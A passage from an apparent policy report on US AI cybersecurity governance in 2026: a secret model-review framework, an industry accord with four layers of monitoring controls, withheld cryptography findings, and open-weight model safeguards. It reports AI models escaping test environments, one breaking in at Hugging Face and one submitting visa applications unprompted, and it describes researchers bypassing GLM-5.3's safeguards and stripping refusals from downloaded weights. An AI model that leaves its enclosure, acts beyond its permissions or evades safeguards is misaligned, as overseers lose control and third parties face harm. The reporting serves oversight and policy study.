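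The framework covers only closed models. Officials told the companies at the August 4 meeting that it would not apply to open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. The exemption was a setback for Amodei, who had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. It leaves out the models that nobody can recall after release, whereas the developer of a closed model can still cut off a customer who misuses it.

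Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a developer that knew the tests could train its model to score just below the threshold, and the tests might themselves contain useful attacks. These reasons are much weaker for the framework, which deals with matters such as confidentiality, protection against untrustworthy insiders and the terms of government access. The order doesn't require the framework to be secret, although it does require a classified benchmark.

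National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended the flexible approach at a conference in Las Vegas that week. He argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" its approval. This is a serious objection to writing specific tests into a regulation, since models' abilities change every few months. But a regulation could specify who must submit a model, how long officials may keep it and how a developer can appeal, while letting the NSA change the tests as often as it liked.

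Secrecy also helps some companies more than others. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in The Next Web on September 9 that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework. Open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A start-up that hosts its own model can't plan a release around rules it hasn't read, though its biggest competitors have read them.

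The White House still hadn't published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and no release has been reported since. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed strengthening the order and argued against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

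### The accord of September 29

By September public debate had shifted to AI models acting without instructions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed tests in which their models got outside the test environment. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" was the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to government testing, did not sign.

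Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of controls. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July helps illustrate how these controls are meant to work.

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems. Good monitoring would have caught OpenAI's models when they left their enclosure.
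- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the monitoring works and that somebody repairs any faults, such as the flaw in the enclosure's one link to the outside.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** People from outside the company make their own assessment of the controls.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive the reports and make sure that the company deals with the problems in them.

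The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that there is no formal way to enforce it. The accord also doesn't name a government auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies choose and pay both their AI auditors and their financial auditors, but financial auditors follow standards the company didn't write and answer to a regulator that can punish them, while AI auditors don't yet have such standards or such a regulator.

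A signer that broke its promise might still face legal trouble, because the Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive business practices and has treated broken public promises as deception. It was already investigating several AI companies. The commission would have a fairly simple case against a company that announced an outside audit and never held one.

None of the four layers concerns who may use a model. A company has to monitor how well its model can hack, but the accord doesn't specify what it should do with the results. The company would comply whether it sold the model to everyone, restricted it to 20 customers or used it only internally. The accord doesn't mention trusted partners or the June order's review. An auditor working under it would check whether OpenAI's monitoring had caught a runaway model, but would have no reason to check whether OpenAI had wrongly refused a small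 hospital access to GPT-6 Cyber.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a shift from the June order towards lighter regulation. The two can coexist, though, because the order covers a model's hacking ability before release, while the accord covers a company's control over its own models at all times. The signers also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law, according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

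### The task force and its dates

In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials from several agencies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs include Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. On October 15 it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

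The task force's first action was firmer than the accord. After a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, the task force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and fix it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The accord gave the task force no way to penalise a company that failed to report such behaviour.

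On December 3 the task force met with the six signers and agreed on dates. The table gives these dates as Stan (2026) reported them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
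| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies have to hire auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If they have only just started by January, the board committees may have little to read then. The companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian news report. Three of the signers founded this industry body, so the companies under audit will have a large say in what the audit should cover.

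### Could a developer refuse?

The clause against mandatory licensing lets a developer refuse the review, but it limits only what officials may create under one section of the order. The order's general provisions preserve every power that agencies already have, including the export-control power that Lutnick used against Anthropic. His letter was therefore consistent with the order's wording, though it fitted badly with the idea of a voluntary review.

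The June cases of Anthropic and OpenAI are the best evidence of how much choice a developer has. By the government's account, Anthropic refused a request and the export order followed. OpenAI accepted one and launched 13 days late. Any other developer that receives a White House request will know about both cases.

Legal doubts about the export order don't help such a developer much. It might well win in court, but a frontier model keeps its lead for only a few months, so a victory a year later would be worth little. TechTarget (2026) also questions whether a review is really voluntary for vendors that sell, or hope to sell, to federal agencies. After the Pentagon dispute, a vendor would be reckless to assume that refusing a review wouldn't affect its contracts. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes the framework as voluntary "with mandatory implications" in the full title of its alert, *Trump’s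 AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

Fear only partly explains the large developers' cooperation, because they wanted some federal review. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024, long before anyone threatened them, and OpenAI has asked Congress and the administration to make testing compulsory for every company at the top of the market. A company also gains some protection if government testers have examined a model that later causes harm. Testing therefore seems truly voluntary, at least for the companies that have accepted it so far. Government approval of customers is less voluntary. OpenAI objected to it publicly on the day it complied, and Anthropic accepted Lutnick's list only because it would otherwise have had no Mythos 5 customers.

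The voluntary form also leaves developers with fewer protections. A licensing law would require them to submit their models, but it would normally include published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right to go to court. The order includes none of these. If officials kept a model for 45 days instead of 30, the developer could not sue over the delay, because the order creates no enforceable rights. It could release the model anyway, but it would risk another letter from the Commerce Department.

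## Withheld cryptography findings, December 2026

Federal review covers models before their release, but in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also had research results to withhold. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in cryptography in everyday use, and the NSA reportedly asked both companies to stop this research. A provider can't take back an attack that someone has already read, even by closing their account.

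### What an attack on cryptography puts at risk

Cryptography scrambles a shopper's card number on its way to an online shop and lets her browser check that the site is genuine. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists other uses, from bank logins and private chats to cars and city power grids. All of these uses depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A faster way to solve one of them threatens every system that relies on it.

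Such a method is dual-use in the same way as an exploit. A bank's engineers need to know about it so that they can replace what is weak, and a spy can use it to read messages. The repair is much harder than fixing the web shop's order form, because nobody can patch a weakness in the mathematics. Every website, router and bank has to move to a different cryptographic method, and moving doesn't protect messages that a spy has already recorded. In an example from Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, a bank sends a customer's passport image and face scan to an identity-checking company. The customer can't change her face, so the scan might still be useful to somebody who stores that traffic today and decrypts it years later.

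### Two sets of results

On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which underlies two new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both are post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break much of today's cryptography if anyone built a large enough one. One paper describes a new quantum attack on the mathematical problems behind the two standards, but at the key sizes people use, it is far slower than existing attacks. Vadim Lyubashevsky, a cryptographer at IBM, said in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs. The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in a related type of lattice method.

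Anthropic had first shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government. More than 20 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which published its assessment on the same day as the papers. The group advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards.

The secret leaked anyway, according to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. On November 29 Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted the main paper's title in scrambled form, and somebody had unscrambled it by 7:10 the next morning. Knodel (2026) notes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that news of the review group itself fed the rumours, because people took coordination as a sign of catastrophe. The mathematician Elliot Glazer accused Anthropic and everyone else who had kept quiet for weeks of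 causing "unnecessary panic". He has a point in hindsight, since the result was harmless, but Anthropic had good reason to let outsiders check that before it published.

The second set of results is still secret. On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that the findings were theirs and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

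| | Lattice papers | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic, with unreleased Claude models | OpenAI and Anthropic separately, while testing unreleased models |
| What they concern | The mathematics behind two new post-quantum standards | Some cryptography now in use, which nobody has officially named |
| Who saw them first | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government, which informed Britain |
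| What the public has | The papers, and an assessment by outside experts | Official assurances and advice to upgrade |

### What the governments concluded

The American agencies judged that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", and officials repeated this at the accord meeting on December 3, according to CNA. The NSA still urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. The two messages are compatible because replacing encryption takes years, but together they confused people. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption but think businesses should still upgrade quickly.

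Britain's National Cyber Security Centre provided the closest thing to an outside check. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, adds that Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to use it. But Whitehouse had learned of the discovery from the NSA through classified channels, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

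Existing deadlines show how slow the change is. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that in June President Trump ordered agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods by 2030 for exchanging keys and 2031 for digital signatures, and to finish everything by 2035. Britain kept its timetable, and NIST, the US standards agency, promised a faster one without giving dates. OpenAI and Anthropic, who know what the weaknesses are, plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. This is easier for them than for a power grid because they are young companies with few old machines, but they evidently don't consider 2030 soon enough for themselves.

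### The request to pause

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The NSA did not immediately respond to questions from AFP, whose report Khaleej Times published as *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They hadn't broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked the companies to pause. VandeHei couldn't establish whether all of them did.

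OpenAI and Anthropic announced no pause in their December 5 statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to prevent the models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. AFP took the statement as apparent confirmation that tests were continuing. The statement would also be consistent with a partial pause, since a company can test a new model's abilities without trying to improve the attacks it finds.

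As reported, this was a request, not an order. But the government says it issued the June export order against Anthropic after a request was refused. VandeHei's article reports that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If so, the review that Executive Order 14409 describes as voluntary has at times worked like licensing, without the protections of a licensing law.

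### How long would a secret last?

The case for secrecy is that defenders need time. A bank can install a software update in a day, but some equipment has its cryptography built into the hardware, so somebody has to find and replace each device. Publishing an attack now would help a spy agency immediately, but most defenders would need years of work to benefit from it.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who helped lay the foundations of modern cryptography, accepts part of this. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use. It opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or "a handful of AI laboratories". Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which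 cite her, have an interest in not being told to stop, but these interests don't make the argument wrong.

Both sides agree that the methods should stay secret for now, but they disagree about whether to look for more. Officials fear that China could steal the labs' work, according to VandeHei. The best reason for a pause is that undiscovered results can't be stolen. But if a foreign laboratory would soon find the same weakness anyway, a pause would only delay American defenders in learning about it.

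There is some evidence that others would find it soon. OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in recent months, although they haven't said whether the weaknesses are the same. Anthropic forecast in June that many rivals would match its Mythos models within a year. Public warnings also help anyone searching. The NSA told operators to remove several methods that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use widely, but didn't claim that anyone had broken them. The next day, Google and Mozilla announced moves away from one common method. A foreign cryptographer can use these announcements to draw up a short list of methods to study.

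In 1974 IBM's researchers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, but kept it quiet after discussions with the NSA. Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it independently in 1990. Sixteen years would be long enough to replace almost all vulnerable systems. But very few people outside government were looking for such attacks in the 1970s, and now anyone with a strong enough model can look. The current findings might stay secret for only a year or two, which would help companies that can replace their systems by 2027 but leave many others exposed. That is a good reason to withhold the methods for a while, but a weak one for a long pause in research.

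### The voluntary review of the 1980s

The NSA had this argument with university researchers almost fifty years ago. It had little competition in cryptography until the mid-1970s, when academics at Stanford and MIT began to publish methods that anybody could use. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, told the engineers' association IEEE that papers at its conferences might break weapons export rules. MIT stopped mailing out copies of a paper on what became RSA encryption while its lawyers studied the question. At a conference that October, the Stanford professor Martin Hellman presented his students' papers himself, because the university could more easily defend a professor than a student.

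The next year the government put secrecy orders on two patent applications, one from George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It withdrew both orders after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried negotiating, and in 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel.

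In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review:

- The NSA would invite authors to send it their cryptography papers before publication.
- It would answer promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed.
- An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five people with security clearances. The NSA's director would choose two, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from a list supplied by the council.
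- The committee could only advise, and the author remained free to publish.

Davida dissented. He thought that even voluntary restraint would damage research that private citizens and businesses needed to protect their own data.

Some researchers sent papers to the NSA during the 1980s, and it asked for changes to few of them. Others never took part. At MIT, authors could send a paper to the NSA and to their colleagues at the same time, which made the review little more than a courtesy. The best-known failure came in 1989, when Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But copies had already gone to outside reviewers, and one of them passed the paper to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. In the 1990s the main fight moved to export rules for encryption software,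 and the voluntary review faded away.

### When a few companies hold the results

The review of the 1980s was mild partly because the NSA had little to bargain with. Professors build careers on publishing, and a university could tell a student to ignore the agency's advice. OpenAI and Anthropic can withhold a result without harming anybody's career, and they need the government's goodwill for contracts and releases. The NSA also has to ask only a few companies rather than a scattered profession. IBM and Xerox both agreed to its requests, which suggests that companies may be easier to persuade.

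Under the 1981 plan, authors could take a disagreement to a committee, and academics had a say in who sat on it. Nobody has announced anything like it for the current findings. The companies that found the weaknesses and the NSA, which also breaks foreign codes and could exploit those weaknesses, decide between themselves what everyone else may know. The Cryptography Incident Review Group would be a natural starting point for a new committee, since it assessed the lattice papers within days. Committee members would need security clearances, which could rule out many of the best cryptographers because they aren't American.

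The group has asked the labs to report which systems they attacked, which held up, and how much effort they spent. This would help defenders choose replacements and would reveal much less than publishing a working attack. Neither company promised to do this in the December 5 statement.

In 1985, a withheld paper stayed secret until someone leaked it or had the same idea. An AI model that has found a weakness can probably find it again for another user, so keeping the result secret also requires controlling what the model will do. The two companies are therefore adding safeguards to models they already sell. These safeguards will also hinder cryptographers who need a strong attacker to test new designs, and the companies haven't announced a way to vet them for access.

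## Open-weight models: rules without a gate

OpenAI and Anthropic can add safeguards to models they already sell, but Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, can't do so once it has published a model. It can only test the model beforehand and attach a licence.

### What the licences forbid

Meta's licences for its Llama models include a policy that forbids users to create malware or interfere with computer systems. The "responsible AI" licences have similar bans. For example, the BigCode project's licence for StarCoder, a 2023 programming model, bans generating malware.

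Chinese developers usually set fewer conditions. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence (Sivesind, 2026, in *Alert*) and did the same with its successor, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The MIT licence lets people do almost anything with the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot AI wrote its own licence for Kimi K3. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that, under it, some businesses selling access to the model need a separate agreement, and products above certain user or revenue thresholds must carry branding. Neither condition applies to companies that use the model only internally.

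Permissive terms make commercial sense. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption of Chinese models helps developers improve them, and the improvements attract more users.

Meta's ban on hacking does affect some users, such as banks, whose lawyers will read the policy and tell staff to follow it. But someone who uses the model to steal is already willing to commit a federal crime, and breaking a licence adds little to his risk. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool for military use on an early Llama model. Meta's policy forbade military uses, and the company called this one unauthorised, but it could not cut the researchers off by closing an account, because they did not need one to run the model.

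### Would a court enforce them?

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, and Peter Henderson, a computer scientist and lawyer at Princeton, doubt it. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), they start by defining a licence as permission to do something the law would otherwise forbid. For software, that law is usually copyright. American copyright protects only works with human authors, and the Copyright Office has concluded that works a machine produced without a human author don't qualify. A training program sets the billions of numbers in a weights file. If nobody owns a copyright in those numbers, people can copy them without permission and the developer has nothing to license. The same reasoning applies to most of a model's answers.

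The developer could still sue for breach of contract. Lemley and Henderson think that claim might fail too, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to a private version of copyright, even for some material that copyright doesn't protect. In 2024 a federal judge in California used similar reasoning to reject claims by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data, a company that collected public posts from the site. When Lemley and Henderson wrote their paper, no AI developer had tested its use restrictions in court.

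If they are right, developers of open models lack the copyright claim that helped Fortra against criminals who had never accepted its terms. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so it wouldn't apply to someone who got the weights from a friend.

A developer could reply that its engineers chose the training data and designed the model, and a court might find enough human creativity in those choices for copyright to apply. A reply based on contract has firmer support. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced the licence on a CD-ROM of telephone listings even though copyright didn't cover the listings. It reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, restricts only those who accept it. Someone who accepts Meta's terms before downloading Llama is in much the same position as the buyer of that CD-ROM, though courts still disagree about how far the ruling extends.

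Lemley and Henderson don't think it is all bad when terms are unenforceable, since terms can also stop honest research and competition. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. The dispute over enforceability matters less for hacking than for commercial terms, because a developer without logs can seldom tell who broke the licence.

### Safeguards after release

On August 14, Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners took part in the testing, so Z.ai also ran a vetting programme, but only for those two weeks.

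In simulated tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and accuses it of copying Claude. But the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the attacks the firm set, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Government testers got similar results with Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

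Better safeguards might not have lasted. According to AISI, the refusals trained into a model are often easy to reverse once someone has downloaded it. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while the model kept most of its ordinary abilities.

Size is still an obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory even at one byte each. Most people who want to run it will have to rent computers from a company that could ask what they are doing. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the newer GLM model has only 320 billion parameters, which a single well-equipped server can hold.

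### How far behind are the open models?

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older hosted models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. On long attacks through simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such simulations. It had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

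The table adds two estimates for GLM-5.3, the first from the US standards agency NIST.

| Open model | Released in 2026 | Estimated lag on hacking | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April | 5 months on short tasks, longer on networks | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August | About 4 months | NIST |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The last figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests. NIST's estimate for GLM-5.3 puts it four months behind in August, level with models from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That suggests an open model had roughly caught up with the model Anthropic withheld. Epoch AI's estimate puts GLM-5.3 level with models from January or February, before that announcement, so on that estimate it had not caught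 up.

Tests of exploit building support NIST's estimate. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 couldn't get complete control in any of the 41 cases, while the best hosted models averaged 20. By late September, Anthropic had run the same benchmark on GLM-5.3, which built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview had built 56, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic wants mandatory review of open models, so it has a reason to emphasize this result, but the benchmark is public and others can repeat the test.

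Other tests show a wider gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different assessment. On December 1 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a typical cost of $168 a run for the newer model. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting point than intended. If the lag holds, a downloadable model could do the same in the first half of 2027, and its user could remove any safeguards.

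### What a restriction buys

Once an open model can do the same work as a restricted one, attackers no longer need the restricted model, and the restriction mostly hinders defenders. ExploitBench suggests that GLM-5.3 was the first open model able to do the same work as Mythos Preview. If Z.ai kept to its two-week delay, it released the weights on August 28.

| Date | Who could use a Mythos model | Time until GLM-5.3's weights were public |
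|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Launch partners of Project Glasswing | 143 days |
| June 2 | About 150 more organisations | 87 days at most |
| October 6 | Approved applicants to the Cyber Verification Program | None, 39 days too late |

Repairs usually get 90 days, so a launch partner that searched other people's code had 53 days to find flaws if all of them were to be repaired before August 28. A member that joined in June joined too late to do this. The general lag gives similar results. A four-month lag leaves about one month for searching, and a seven-month lag leaves about four. Companies that fix their own code, as Mozilla did, have more time.

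Users also have to install the fix. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one. It combined the two flaws into an exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, for $20.40. An attacker could do the same with other newly published flaws and use the exploits on people who haven't updated yet.

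In principle, vetted users get a new head start with each stronger model. The applicants who got access in October missed the period when only a chosen few had Mythos Preview's abilities, but they got stronger models than Mythos Preview. Help Net Security reported in November that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 flaws in Firefox that earlier AI testing had missed, so newer models can still find flaws in code that AI has already searched. Once a capable open-weight model is released, vetting users for that level of skill is no longer useful, but providers can vet for the next level. They should also loosen the old restrictions. Anthropic's jailbreak scale already implies this, because it gives no weight to abilities that are freely available elsewhere.

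Federal review may shorten the lead. If Chinese developers are progressing independently, 30 days of government testing uses up a quarter of a four-month lead before any outside defender starts work. If those developers rely partly on distilling released models, the review delays them too.

### The case for publishing anyway

This summer the security company Tenzai won a three-month contest to find flaws in the networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. It used Z.ai's open models, according to Metz in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*. Hugging Face relied on GLM 5.2 after its break-in, and neither company had to apply for permission to use the models.

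Downloaded models are also dependable because, as AISI notes, their providers can't change or withdraw them. A company that had built its defences on Claude Fable 5 lost access to it during the June export order, which would not have affected a company with its own copy of Kimi. Running its own copy also lets a company keep its code private. Open models are often cheap, too. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated company network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

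All of this helps attackers too. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsiders his claim from earlier in October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked as open weights in April. He had made that claim because GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month with little visible harm, and he expected such a leak to speed up existing trouble rather than cause a new kind. After a wave of critical flaws that some people called Black October, he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

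His best argument is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page. The October flaws don't settle the question. Researchers had found the worst ones, in the programming language PHP, using hosted models from OpenAI and Google, according to an earlier article in The Next Web. The lack of visible harm is weak evidence, because nobody counts misuse of open models the way Anthropic and OpenAI count the accounts they ban.

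### What Washington has tried

In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, to control exports of model weights as well as chips. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to most countries. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so a strong enough open release from any country would have lifted the control on weaker American models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would stifle innovation and burden companies.

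The 2026 review framework also leaves out open models. This is understandable for Chinese models, because an advance review depends on the developer's cooperation, and Z.ai, for example, has little reason to send its models to the NSA. The exemption is harder to justify for American companies' open models, such as Nvidia's. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company also sells the chips that run open models, has argued that excellent ones "should be used", according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026).

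Congress has paid more attention to the users of Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House committees on homeland security and on China, published a report with 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists the main ones:

- ban Chinese-developed models from government systems and from work on federal contracts
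- remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- stop buyers from using federal cybersecurity grants to pay for them
- extend existing federal restrictions on DeepSeek to other Chinese developers

The chairs worry most about dependence. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different models. In August, 60% of its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere built the model behind its programming tool Cursor on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

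Uren finds the report vague on security. The report warns that ordinary tests might miss hidden problems in Chinese models, but Uren points out that this is true of any AI system. DoorDash, one of the companies the chairs investigated, told them it treats everything its models produce as untrusted.

The proposed bans would not stop attackers, who don't need federal contracts, and could be hard to apply. For example, an engineer at a defence contractor who codes with Cursor is using a model that an American company adapted from a Chinese one. The contractor might not know where the model came from, and whether it counts as "Chinese-developed" would depend on how officials defined the term.

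The chairs accept part of the case for openness. In a July letter to DoorDash, released by the House Committee on Homeland Security, they wrote that open models offer "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers". They were also considering whether defenders had to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap Chinese ones. Their report recommends building up American open models, the idea Uren likes best. That would reduce dependence on China without requiring anyone to apply to OpenAI or Anthropic for access. But an American model good enough to replace GLM-5.3 would probably be about as good at hacking, and its developer couldn't choose who used it either.

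## What statutes require, and what Congress has proposed

A law on AI models that can hack could restrict who may use them, as gun licensing restricts who may own a gun, or it could regulate only how developers test, document and guard their models. California, New York and the European Union have written laws that regulate developers. Several bills in Congress would also let federal officials stop a release, but none has had a floor vote.

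### Promises a company must keep

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

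Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own framework risked little except its reputation. Now, if a developer's framework says it will sell models above a certain score on hacking tests only to vetted customers, the developer breaks California law by selling such a model to everybody. But SB 53 doesn't require the developer to set that score or vet anyone, and the developer may raise the score as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

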